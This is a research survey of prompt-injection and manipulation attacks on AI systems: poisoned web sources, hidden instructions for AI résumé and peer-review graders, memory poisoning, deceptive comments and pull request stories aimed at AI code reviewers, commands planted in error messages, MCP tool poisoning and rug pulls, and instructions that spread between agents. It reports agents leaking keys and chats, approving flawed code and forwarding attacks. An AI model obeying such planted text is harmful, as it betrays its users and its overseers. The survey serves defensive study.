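Filters for prompt injections look for text written to direct the model, so they can miss a false statement that contains no instructions. For example, a sentence giving a supplier's account number is worded the same way whether the number is right or wrong. To catch a wrong number, a filter would have to check it against the correct one.

Better role tags would not solve this either. A model may correctly identify a passage as web content and still treat it as true, because it searched the web for information it lacked.

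Some defences look for signs of tampering instead. Zou and colleagues tried rewording the question and flagging passages with statistically unusual wording, but neither was enough. Zhang and colleagues found that simple checks for anomalies did not reliably identify planted text or its effects. Excluding all pages that users can edit blocked their attack but made the reports worse, because such pages often contain useful information.

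The remaining option is to check the claim itself. Zhu and colleagues tried this on one of their agents. Without defences, its reports adopted the false conclusion 60–76% of the time, depending on the model. Telling the agent to confirm important claims with independent sources lowered this to 37–57%, and having a second agent check the finished report lowered it to 20–58%. Using both gave 15–62%, and for the weakest model the combination was worse than either defence alone. Checking a claim against other sources works only if the attacker has not reached those sources too. The second agent searched the same collection as the first, so it could mistake the planted documents for confirmation.

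### Texts that address their own judge

When an AI grades or ranks a text, the attacker may only need a better score. The AI needs no tools for this attack to work, and it cannot avoid the hostile text because it has to assess that text.

Job applicants have an obvious motive to plant instructions for an AI in their résumés. A person may also open the résumé, so the applicant usually hides the instruction, for example by making it the same colour as the page. Software that extracts the text for the AI still picks it up.

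*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents a defence against this and a benchmark of 104 artificial résumés, 72 of which contain planted instructions. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the screening outcome. Without any defence, all 72 attacks succeeded. With filters that removed hidden text and suspicious wording, 16.7% still succeeded. Placing the résumé in a marked block that the employer's prompt declared to be data stopped every attack, even without the filters.

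The last result is much weaker than it appears, because the screener in the benchmark is a short program rather than a language model. It was written to obey instructions outside the marked block and ignore those inside it, so the success rate of zero follows from its design. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect the block only partly. Results from the role probes support this expectation, since tags often had less effect than the style of the text.

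Hidden text is suspicious in a résumé whatever its wording, so software can search for any text that is hidden. The benchmark's detector does this, and it caught every concealed instruction and flagged none of the 32 clean résumés, although real documents are messier. Barach recommends that a person review flagged résumés, because rejecting them automatically would harm innocent applicants with unusual formatting.

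An applicant can also lie about their qualifications. Barach cites a study of about 200,000 real résumés which found that this can work more reliably than planting instructions. Many screening systems first extract facts such as years of experience and then score those, so a false number reaches the scoring step but an instruction may not. Separating instructions from data cannot prevent this, because the system is meant to use the number as data.

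Some researchers have tried the same trick to get good reviews for their papers. Other researchers normally review a scientific paper before publication, and some now have an AI do part of the review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) collected instructions that authors had hidden in papers on the preprint site arXiv. Most were simple requests for a positive review, but three papers included a detailed outline of the strengths to praise. ICLR, a large AI conference, classed such instructions as research misconduct for its 2026 conference.

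It is hard to tell whether instructions hidden in scientific papers sway AI reviewers, because the reviewers often give favorable reviews anyway. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden instructions could raise the share of acceptance scores to 100%, but many of the models gave such scores more than 95% of the time without any attack. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested some of the instructions found in real papers. The model did not follow an instruction to leave out criticism, and an instruction to write a positive review had no clear effect because the review was positive without it.

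A better test uses an instruction to do something the model would not otherwise do. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), the models never gave a paper 10 out of 10 on their own, so the 10s they gave when a hidden instruction told them to can only have come from that instruction. GPT-5-mini gave that score to 30% of papers and GPT-4o-mini to nearly 57%.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had twelve models review 898 conference papers with and without a hidden request for praise. They measured the effect on papers that had scored below 8 without the request, since those scores had room to rise. The request often lifted weak papers to a score that would normally mean acceptance, though its effect varied sharply between model families. A high acceptance rate alone does not prove that hidden instructions changed the reviews.

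### Hostile text in an agent's memory

Most of these attacks end with the conversation. Some agents, however, keep a memory, which is a set of notes that the application adds to the model's input in later conversations. If an agent saves a note based on a hostile email, the note can influence the agent weeks later, when the user is working on something else.

Suppose the email assistant reads a stranger's email and notes that the user's accountant wants tax records sent to a certain address. The note would remain even if the user deleted the email. The email had a tool tag, but the note may reach the model as part of its own memory, with no record of where the claim came from. If Ye and colleagues are right about role confusion, the note's style could make this worse, because the model wrote it and may recognise its own writing.

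One of the agents in Zhu and colleagues' experiment did something similar within a single task. It compressed what it read into a memory and wrote its report from that. The researchers inspected its records and found that it had picked up false evidence early, stored it, and reused it in the report. Attacks that persist between conversations are also no longer only theoretical. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, includes poisoned memory among four attacks on agents that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026.

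### How common are planted instructions?

Google researchers searched for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that captures two to three billion web pages each month. They looked for typical phrases, used Google's Gemini model to assess whether each one was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless articles about prompt injection, which suggests that a filter based on phrases alone would block many legitimate pages.

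The genuine cases included pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, and instructions telling AI systems to stay away. A small number were attempts to steal data or delete files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not publish a total, but it found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

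*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports a search of 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 snapshot. The researchers confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or roughly eight pages in a million. Site owners had planted about 81% of the instructions. Many of these owners wanted to disrupt or identify the automated programs that copy their pages, or to forbid the reuse of their content. Cases from two other sources brought the total to 15,387, of which only 13 were attempts to steal data.

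These instructions rarely worked. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four formats. The models obeyed in 3.9% of runs when they received a page as plain text and in 1.1% when they received its underlying code, which contains signs that the text was hidden. In six runs, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway. Most of the attempts were unsophisticated, so the figures do not show what a skilled attacker could achieve.

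Both scans relied on known phrases and could not reach pages behind a login, so they missed an unknown number of cases. They also did not look for false claims, which a search for typical phrases cannot find. False claims are probably far more common, since a page can mislead an AI even if its author never thought about AI.

Planted instructions are much more common where the writer expects an AI to read the text and stands to gain from its assessment. Barach cites a study that found hidden instructions in about 1% of real résumés, a share that had risen over the previous one to two years.

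## What happens when an AI reviews or works on hostile code?

An AI that reviews code for security flaws is in much the same position as one that screens résumés, because whoever wrote the code may want a particular result. Programmers usually propose a change to a shared project as a *pull request*, which contains the changed code, a title and a description. A reviewer then approves or rejects it. *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry count in which AI helped review 14% of 40.3 million pull requests.

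Much of a program is ordinary language, such as comments that explain the code, descriptive names and documentation, most of which doesn't affect what the program does. The computer skips comments, and a function named "check password" might not check anything. A language model reads all of this text, along with configuration files, error messages and test results. An attacker can therefore put a reassuring comment above a dangerous line without changing how the line works.

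A reviewer can't ignore all comments, because many are true and useful. Suppose a function looks up an order without checking that it belongs to the customer who requested it. That is a flaw unless another part of the program has already checked this. Someone may claim in a comment that it has, and the reviewer may not have that part of the program to confirm it.

A coding agent can also run what it reads. It installs packages, runs tests, and acts on the resulting errors. Hostile code can therefore cause a reviewer to approve dangerous code, or an agent to carry out the attacker's commands on its user's computer.

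### Misleading comments

*LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) reports that misleading comments have little effect on whether models find flaws in code. Thornton wrote 100 short programs, each with one known flaw, and gave them to eight models to review. One version of each program had no comments, and another had misleading ones, such as a false claim that a security team had approved the code. Without comments, the five commercial models found 89–96% of the flaws and the three open models found 53–72%. The misleading comments changed these rates by at most five percentage points, sometimes upwards, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

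In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) got the opposite result with comments that an AI tailored to each reviewer. They created 125 test cases by having a model write new functions for real open-source projects, each with a flaw that could crash the program. Four AI vulnerability detectors examined the functions. When a detector found the flaw, the attacking model read its explanation and wrote comments to counter it, in ten styles, revising each up to five times. For 91–100% of the flaws a detector had found, one of these comments changed its verdict to "safe".

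The same experiment largely explains Thornton's result. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru instead placed one fixed comment above each flaw, asserting that the code there was safe, only 3–17% of verdicts changed. Thornton's comments were also fixed in advance. It seems that a comment often changes the verdict if it answers the reviewer's specific objection, but rarely if it only asserts that the code is safe.

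The number of attempts also matters, because the attacker needs only one success. Ten styles, each with an original and five revisions, allow up to 60 attempts per flaw. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, but the detectors' verdicts varied somewhat between runs, so repetition alone would have changed some of them. Tailoring the comments still helped. Before any revision, a single comment changed between 15% and 37% of verdicts, depending on its style.

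A real attacker with access to the same detector and its explanations could make these attempts in private. But two of the detectors were small specialised models, and the other two ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The leading models of 2026 might resist such attempts much better.

Comments written as a step-by-step security analysis worked best, changing 81% of verdicts. Invented reports from security tools changed 70–74%, and invented test results 46%. A plain one-line note still changed 69%, so the claim itself accounted for much of the effect. Wu and Nita-Rotaru argue that a detector adopts the false premises of a step-by-step analysis and continues reasoning from them. This resembles the forged reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments, although nobody probed these detectors to see whether they mistook the comments for their own reasoning.

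### The story that comes with a change

A pull request's description gives the attacker more room than a comment does. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) reversed past fixes for publicly known vulnerabilities, restoring the old flaws. They submitted the results under 15 kinds of cover story, keeping the code the same. Eight review agents examined 1,062 of these pull requests. The agents could search the project, and their instructions did not mention security.

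Agents often rejected stories they could check against the code, such as a false claim that the change included tests. Stories about things outside the project, such as an earlier approval or the needs of other software, worked much better. With these, the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of the pull requests. GLM-5, an open model otherwise among the better reviewers, did worst when the story was an earlier approval. When the changes it had approved on that basis came with other stories, it rejected more than 80% of them, so it could usually find something wrong with the code.

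Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 resisted best, and Opus pointed out the deception in about a quarter of its reviews. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-nano scored low partly because the benchmark includes only pull requests that at least one of the two had approved in an earlier round. The attackers also had only one attempt at each review.

Mitropoulos and colleagues allowed more attempts. They recreated the automatic review set-ups of ten real projects that use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and submitted 17 reversed fixes. Claude Code approved nine at the first attempt and seven more after the attacker revised the description up to three times. When the researchers removed the description and told Claude Code to ignore the other commentary, it approved only one of these 16 changes, so the other 15 approvals had depended on that text. GitHub's Copilot, tested with a single attempt, approved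 the change or gave an unclear answer in 12 of 34 cases. The researchers had picked those 34 because four other models had missed the flaws when told that the code was safe.

In the earlier experiment with four models, the person asking for the review said the code was safe, and detection fell by 16 to 93 percentage points. These figures overstate the damage, because the researchers checked the answers by hand and found that most of the original detections had flagged something other than the real flaw. The share of flaws correctly identified fell from 31% to 3% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 41% to 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 33% to 29% for DeepSeek V3, so with those last two the assurance mostly removed false alarms.

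*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in eight models. The researchers kept the code the same and changed the author's reputation, the wording of the task, or the result of an earlier scan. Reassuring details usually made a model less likely to call any code vulnerable, and alarming details made it more likely to, but neither helped it distinguish flawed code from sound code. An attacker can exploit this by supplying only reassuring details. A simulated attack with a forged scan report and forged information about the change suppressed up to 97% of earlier detections.

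### Malware that addresses AI scanners

Some malware now contains text meant for AI scanners. Koi Security found an example on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages. The package posed as a version of a popular code-checking tool and contained a sentence assuring any AI reader that the code was legitimate. The sentence served no purpose in the program, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malware Manipulates AI Detection in Latest npm Package Breach*. Koi's scanner flagged the package because of that sentence.

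Other attackers try to stop the analysis altogether. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a sample of the Shai-Hulud malware with text designed to trigger a model's safety rules and make it refuse to examine the file. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) presents this as a practical trick against simple scanners that pass the start of a file directly to a model. It doesn't defeat conventional scanners, which match known patterns or observe what a program does. An AI scanner could hold any file the model refuses to examine until someone inspects it.

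In March 2026 the internet company Cloudflare found scripts on its hosting service that contained thousands of lines of notices in several languages telling AI systems that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that the company's researchers then added such notices to 100 scripts they knew to be malicious or abusive and gave them to seven models. One of the cheaper models flagged 90% of the original scripts but only 67% of those with a moderate number of notices, up to 20. At 1,000 notices, most models treated the repetition as a sign of fraud.

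Cloudflare also reports that the share of a file made up of notices is crucial to whether models flag it. On average, the models flagged 67.3% of the original scripts, 53.3% when notices made up less than 1% of the file, and 99% when they made up more than a quarter. File size may account for much of the difference, because notices make up a tiny share mostly in large files, where the models did badly anyway. They caught nearly all the original scripts under 500 kilobytes but only 12–18% of those over three megabytes.

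In the npm and Cloudflare cases, the text failed to hide the code from the researchers who reported it. Malware that escapes notice because of its text is less likely to appear in such reports, so we can't tell from these cases how often the method works.

### Removing comments or adding a second model

Cloudflare recommends removing comments before the analysis, but false claims elsewhere in the code would remain. The sentence in the npm package, for example, was stored as a value in the program rather than in a comment. A pull request's description would also remain. When Mitropoulos and colleagues removed the descriptions from the 16 changes Claude Code had approved, it rejected 11 of them. When they also told it to ignore the remaining commentary, it rejected 15.

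Removing comments from code also removes the true ones. Thornton advises against it because DeepSeek Chat found 93% of the flaws with misleading comments in place and 89% with no comments. But that drop is no larger than the changes Thornton treats elsewhere as statistically insignificant, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 detected about three to four percentage points more flaws without comments. These results do not settle whether losing the true comments matters.

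Telling the reviewer to distrust comments takes almost no effort, and a similar instruction corrected all 12 of Copilot's failures, but those attackers could not revise their text. When Wu and Nita-Rotaru let the attacker revise its comments to get around such an instruction, the instruction helped only one of the four detectors. The table gives the share of flaws that each detector found in the clean code but then declared safe. In the last two columns, the attacker could revise its comments to get around the defence.

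| Detector | One fixed comment | Tailored comments | Tailored comments, detector told to distrust them | Tailored comments, after a separate review without comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul | 10.5% | 97.4% | 93.9% | 49.6% |
| VulnLLM-R | 6.3% | 91.2% | 93.8% | 0% |
| Vul-RAG | 2.6% | 95.5% | 42.3% | 49.5% |
| VulTrial | 17.3% | 100% | 99.0% | 96.2% |

VulTrial already uses several AI reviewers, but having more models read the same hostile text did not protect it. One agent looks for flaws, another defends the code, and a review board decides. In 70% of the successful attacks, the false comment convinced the agent looking for flaws. In the rest, that agent objected, but the defending agent used the comment to persuade the board.

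The comments cannot influence the verdict of the separate review in the last column. Such a review helps only if hostile text cannot reverse its verdict afterwards. No attack succeeded against VulnLLM-R, which kept the verdict, but nearly every attack still worked against VulTrial, where later agents could overturn it.

Wu and Nita-Rotaru got their most consistent results by having a second model delete every comment that the visible code could not confirm. Fewer than 3% of the attack comments then succeeded. This figure makes the filter look more effective than it would by the table's measure, because it counts individual comments, while the table counts flaws for which at least one comment worked. The attacker also could not revise its comments to get past the filter. An adaptive attack might do considerably better, since the filter is also a model reading hostile text.

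In a simpler arrangement, Thornton had a model review each program with and without comments, and kept every flaw that either review found. This raised detection to 96.1%. A false comment can't cancel a flaw found in the version without comments, but the system also keeps the false alarms from both reviews, which Thornton did not measure. Detection was slightly higher, at 96.9%, when the model had to verify the findings of a conventional code-checking program. Such programs could detect every flaw in Thornton's collection, so the method would probably help less with flaws that these programs miss.

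### Commands that reach a coding agent

Many projects start an AI reviewer automatically. Mitropoulos and colleagues describe one such set-up in xbmc, an open-source project, where opening a pull request starts Claude Code on a temporary computer with a copy of the project. The agent reads the change, looks for bugs and security problems, and can approve the pull request. A stranger can therefore get the agent to read their text just by proposing a change. The instructions for these reviews are usually public, so an attacker can practise on a copy before submitting an attack that the project has only one chance to catch.

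An agent with more tools can do more than approve bad code. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies that planted commands in bug reports, pull requests and configuration files. In two of these, AWI and GitInject, the planted text led an agent to act in an environment the attacker could not control directly. Thornton also cites an attack in which instructions hidden in code comments made Copilot enable unsafe behaviour.

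Fu and colleagues studied commands that arrive in a running program's replies. They built a small to-do list application in four programming languages and divided it between two teams. The attacker controlled the backend, which stores the data and answers requests. The victim's coding agent had to find out why a test involving the backend was failing. When the agent ran the test, the backend returned an error message that included a command disguised as a repair step.

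The researchers tried ten commands, including sending out secret keys, installing a package, deleting the agent's own records, and repeating a test 100 times. The keys were fake, and an attack counted as a success only if the agent completed the action. Across five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attacks succeeded in 2,845 of 3,000 trials, or 94.8%.

The agent is again a confused deputy. The team that runs the backend is entitled to report its errors, and the agent needs those reports to do its job, but the team has no authority over the victim's keys or files.

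Agents obeyed the same command far more often when it appeared in an error message than in a document or log file. Fu and colleagues tested three of the commands with identical wording in each place, and made sure that the agent read it. GPT-5.4-mini obeyed 9% of the time when the command was in a document, 36% in a log file and 93% in an error message from the backend. Claude Sonnet 4.5 obeyed 2%, 58% and 98% of the time. A security test that plants commands only in documents could therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

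The overall figure of 94.8% comes from a basic research agent that acted without human approval. Attacks on the finished products, also running without approval, succeeded in 61.3% of trials for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 58.7% for Claude Code. They succeeded almost every time when the action was routine in debugging, such as looking up the computer's network address or installing a package. Neither product carried out the original commands to loosen a file's permissions or add a login key. When the researchers reworded these two commands less explicitly, the attacks succeeded in 33–47% of trials, so the products' resistance depended partly on how the commands were worded.

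A planted command can also spread from one agent to another. Fu and colleagues had an agent copy the command into a new test file. A second agent, with no memory of the first, ran the file, obeyed the command, and wrote it into another file for the next agent. With each of the three models tested, the chain continued for all five steps of the experiment.

A general warning that test results might contain unsafe instructions did little to prevent these attacks, which still succeeded in 94.7% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66% with GPT-5.4-mini. A strict policy that listed forbidden kinds of action lowered these rates to 6% and 11.3%, but the agents then completed only 60.7% and 20.7% of legitimate tasks that involved similar actions. Installing a package can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it, but a ban on that kind of action forbids it either way.

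A second model can also approve or block each action before the agent takes it. In *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (August 2026), veganmosfet reported that a coding agent with such a check ran untrusted code from the internet in 6 of 10 trials, and the second model blocked the other 4.

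## Can the description of a tool or of another agent take over an AI?

A hostile tool description reaches a coding agent before the agent calls any tools, because the application lists the available tools in the model's input. A hostile error message reaches the agent only when it runs something.

### How an agent learns what it can use

Many applications get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an *MCP server*. One server might give access to the user's email and another to a calendar, and the two may have different authors. The application requests a list of tools from each server, which returns each tool's name, arguments, and a description in ordinary language. The application adds this information to the model's input, often in the system prompt. When the model calls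 a tool, the application passes the call to the server that provides it.

The model knows a tool only by this entry. Faghih, Wang and colleagues point out in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (2025) that nothing ensures that the description matches what the tool does. The model also reads the descriptions from all the servers in the same sequence, so text about one tool can affect how the model uses another.

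A model can't ignore all the instructions in a tool's description, because it needs some of them to use the tool correctly. A calendar tool might require dates in a certain format, for example. The tool's author has the authority to explain that format, but not to tell the model what to do with the user's files or the email tool. The model has to work out which instructions the author has the authority to give.

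Agents can also describe themselves to one another. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025, an agent's provider publishes an *agent card*, a file at a standard web address that lists the agent's name, purpose and skills. An *orchestrator*, an agent that assigns work to others, fetches the cards, adds their text to its input, and chooses an agent for the job. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) stresses that no person reviews the card first. An attacker needs only a cheap web domain to publish one, and the card can influence the orchestrator before the attacker's agent has done any work.

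### Orders hidden in a description

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), from Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, introduced the term *tool poisoning* for hostile instructions in a tool's description. The company's researchers wrote a tool that added two numbers. Its description also contained instructions to read the user's configuration file and private login key and pass their contents to the tool as an extra argument. When the researchers tried it in Cursor, a coding agent, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the tool's malicious server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the confirmation window didn't show the whole argument, so the user couldn't see the key.

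The attacker's tool doesn't have to run for the attack to work. In another test, Cursor had a trusted email tool and the adding tool, whose description now contained an instruction to send all email to the attacker's address. Cursor followed it even when the user had named a different recipient. Invariant Labs calls this *shadowing*, and the agent is again a confused deputy.

A poisoned description can also stay inactive until a trigger phrase appears in the conversation. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes one that makes the model forward the conversation to the attacker when the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The attacker could instead choose a phrase, such as the name of an internal project, that appears only in valuable conversations.

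In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often such attacks work. They added a poisoned tool to the tool list of each of 45 real MCP servers, then gave the agent an ordinary request. An attack succeeded if the agent called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. Across 20 model configurations and more than 1,300 test cases, the average success rate was 36.5%. The highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

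The most successful attacks shadowed a trusted tool by changing an argument in a call the user had asked for, such as the recipient of an email. They succeeded 46.7% of the time. Attacks that added an unrelated action succeeded 36.7% of the time when the user asked for the poisoned tool's supposed function, and 26.7% when the user asked for something else. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed argument is harder to notice because the agent still calls the tool the user wanted.

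The models almost never recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, the agent usually just ignored the instruction. In 18.9% of failures, it called the poisoned tool itself, which the benchmark doesn't count as a successful attack even though the description had clearly influenced the agent.

Switching on reasoning made the attacks more effective, raising their success rate from 14% to 42% for the smallest Qwen3 model and from 17% to 51% for the largest. Wang and colleagues also conclude that larger models are often more vulnerable, but the evidence is mixed, since the second-smallest of the four Qwen3 models resisted best with reasoning on and off. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of late 2026.

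### The WhatsApp demonstration

A user who checks a tool before installing it may still be vulnerable, because the server can change the description later. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combines such a change with shadowing. The user's agent had access to a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages. The attack went like this:

1. The user installed a second server, which the attacker controlled. It offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day, with a harmless description, and the user approved it.
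2. The next time the server started, it supplied a different description for the same tool. This one contained instructions to send any outgoing WhatsApp message to the attacker's number and to include the user's recent chats.
3. When the agent next sent a message, it used the trusted WhatsApp tool but followed these instructions. The chats went to the attacker in what looked like an ordinary message.

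The user had two chances to stop this. The first was the approval in step 1, but the description was harmless then, and the application did not notify the user of the later change. Security researchers call such a switch a *rug pull*.

The user had a second chance to notice the attack when Cursor asked them to confirm the outgoing message. The window named the trusted WhatsApp tool and showed a phone number, which a user who relies on a contact list might not recognise as wrong. The message looked like only a short greeting. The stolen chats were further along the same line, past the right-hand edge of the window, so the user would have had to scroll sideways to see them, and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

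WhatsApp's encryption didn't help, because the agent could already read the chats. Isolating the attacker's server from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped either, because the fact-of-the-day tool never ran. The attack could take only chats already in the model's input. Invariant Labs gives no success rate.

The company then tried the attack without a malicious server, by sending the user a WhatsApp message with similar instructions. This was harder, and worked only after the researchers made the text look like part of the tool's output. Even then, the attack obtained the user's contacts but not the chats. Invariant Labs suggests that models may treat tool descriptions as more authoritative than tool results.

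Text written for one place often fails in another. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks written for tool results into tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on a Qwen3 model, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. An agent reads a tool result in the middle of a task and can act on a command there at once, but it reads a description before it has any task, and the moved commands did not specify when they applied. Neither experiment shows that one place is always more dangerous than the other.

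### Winning the selection without an order

An attacker may only need the agent to choose their tool over someone else's. The agent then sends the tool whatever data the user's task requires, such as a document to translate, and receives the tool's answer.

Faghih and colleagues tested how much wording alone affects which tool a model chooses. In each test, the model had a request and two tools that did the same thing, one with its original description and one with an edited description. They ran every test with the tools in both orders, because models tend to favour whichever tool comes first. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%.

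The table shows how many times as often each model correctly used the edited tool as the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| The same claim, plus a request to use the tool whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim that someone actively maintains the tool | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.3 | 1.1 |
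| Claim that over 100,000 users trust the tool | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| An example of how to use the tool | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Several of these edits together, with a longer description | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The claim to be the most effective tool contains no instruction, yet it more than tripled the tool's relative use in both models. The effect also appeared in the other eight models tested. It was strongest in o4-mini, a reasoning model, which used the tool whose description included both the claim and the request in 87% of cases and never used the unedited one.

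Because the two tools were identical, the experiment shows that wording can sway a choice between equal tools, but not that it can make a model choose a worse one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to study a more realistic choice. Agents shopping for customers could search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and pay for an order. In some runs, a business's description contained fake awards, invented reviews, scare stories about its competitors or planted instructions.

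Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these, and GPT-4.1 mostly resisted them too. GPT-4o and two small open models did much worse. Planted instructions often diverted all their payments to the manipulative business, and fake awards and reviews also won it more payments from the two open models. GPT-4.1 was harder to sway here than when it chose between identical tools, probably because it could compare menus, prices and services in the market and so depended less on what a business claimed about itself.

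The agents resisted false claims but still chose poorly among offers. In a separate test, every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, accepting the first of three 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and market. Sonnet 4.5 reached 100% in some conditions. A dishonest business could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from improving its description.

Persuasion can continue after the selection, when the agents negotiate. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues had a model invent about 30,000 bargaining tactics from Wikipedia articles. Many were absurd, such as a claim that a treaty capped the price of coffee beans. A buyer's agent tried them on a seller's agent that valued each bean at $4. The seller accepted less than that in 0.2% of negotiations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.5% with GPT-5 and 17.1% with the small model Qwen3-4B.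 In 1,000 negotiations without the tactics, GPT-5 never sold at a loss. Even a 0.5% rate could be costly for an agent that makes thousands of purchases or sales.

Manipulative agent cards already exist, but agent cards of any kind are rare. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them harmless, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised an agent for analysing cryptocurrencies. Its marketing copy included the claim that this agent should be the top recommendation whenever someone wanted such a tool. The reviewers judged only the cards' text, so the count doesn't show how many of the agents behaved honestly.

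### From one agent to the next

If an attacker takes over one agent, other agents may be at risk, because they receive its output as input and may trust it more than they would trust a stranger. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes group chats in which, once one agent broke the rules protecting sensitive information, others often did too.

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that a single message spread through a whole test group. On an internal company platform, over 100 agents, running on models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 variants, acted for different people. They posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded goods. The researchers sent one agent a message presented as a relay game. It contained instructions for the agent to retrieve its owner's private wallet data, send the data back, and pass the message on to another agent.

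The message reached all six agents in the test group. Each one disclosed private data, chose the next recipient and forwarded the instructions, with no further action from the attacker. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents reached limits on how many actions they could take. It used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners would have had to pay for. This one case with six agents shows that such spread is possible, but not how likely it is in a larger network.

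In Fu and colleagues' experiment, a planted command also passed through a chain of agents, but each agent copied it into a file for the next. On Microsoft's platform, an attack could spread even when the wording changed. The researchers told one agent that it was another agent's "onboarding buddy" and should ask about its setup and report back. The first agent wrote its own friendly questions, and over five messages the second revealed its owner's medical schedule, disability accommodation and emergency contact. The questions didn't point to the attacker, so a filter that searched for copies of the original message would have missed them.

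Some agents resisted the attacks. One wrote a post about protecting privacy that became popular on the platform, and others later repeated its language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research recommends limiting how many times agents can forward a message and recording which agent sent what to whom. The limits would contain an attack even if every agent obeyed it, and the records would help investigators trace it.

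### Pinning, signing and vetting

Several proposed remedies come from ordinary software security. One is *pinning*, in which the application records a *hash* of a description when the user approves it. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it changes if the text changes even slightly. If the hash no longer matches, the application can stop and ask the user to approve the new description. Invariant Labs recommends pinning, which would have caught the switch in the WhatsApp attack but would not have helped with the adding tool, because that tool's description was hostile from the start.

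A *digital signature* shows who published a text. The publisher signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check that the holder of that key signed exactly this text. The Agent2Agent protocol allows providers to sign their cards but doesn't require it. If an orchestrator required signatures, someone who broke into a provider's website could not replace its card without stealing the key. But an attacker can sign their own card just as easily. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues note that a correctly signed card can still contain false claims or hostile instructions.

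Users or software therefore have to check what the description says. A user who saw the adding tool's full description would probably find its mention of login keys suspicious, so showing users the full text would help against crude attacks. Ten days after its first warning, Invariant Labs released a scanner for poisoned and altered descriptions, announced in *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025).

How well automatic review works depends heavily on the model doing it. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues gave nine models agent cards to judge but no access to tools, so a card that fooled a model could not make it act. Of the 310 real cards, people had found 28 suspicious or malicious. GPT-5.5 flagged 25 of those and 5% of the harmless cards. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46% of the harmless cards, which would make it impractical for screening cards.

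The researchers also inserted attacks into real cards. The best judge detected 97% of these attacks and wrongly flagged one of the 60 unaltered cards (1.7%). The nine judges detected between 25.8% and 92.3% of 260 hostile cards written by an AI. The researchers prepared these cards in advance, so the results don't cover an attacker who keeps revising a card until it passes.

No model can tell from a description alone whether a tool is really the most effective one available. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* suggests an independent registry that vets agents before listing them. Faghih and colleagues propose giving models a record of a tool's past behaviour, which a trusted organisation or a shared voting system would collect from other agents. These proposals address honesty more directly, because they let someone compare the description with the tool's behaviour.

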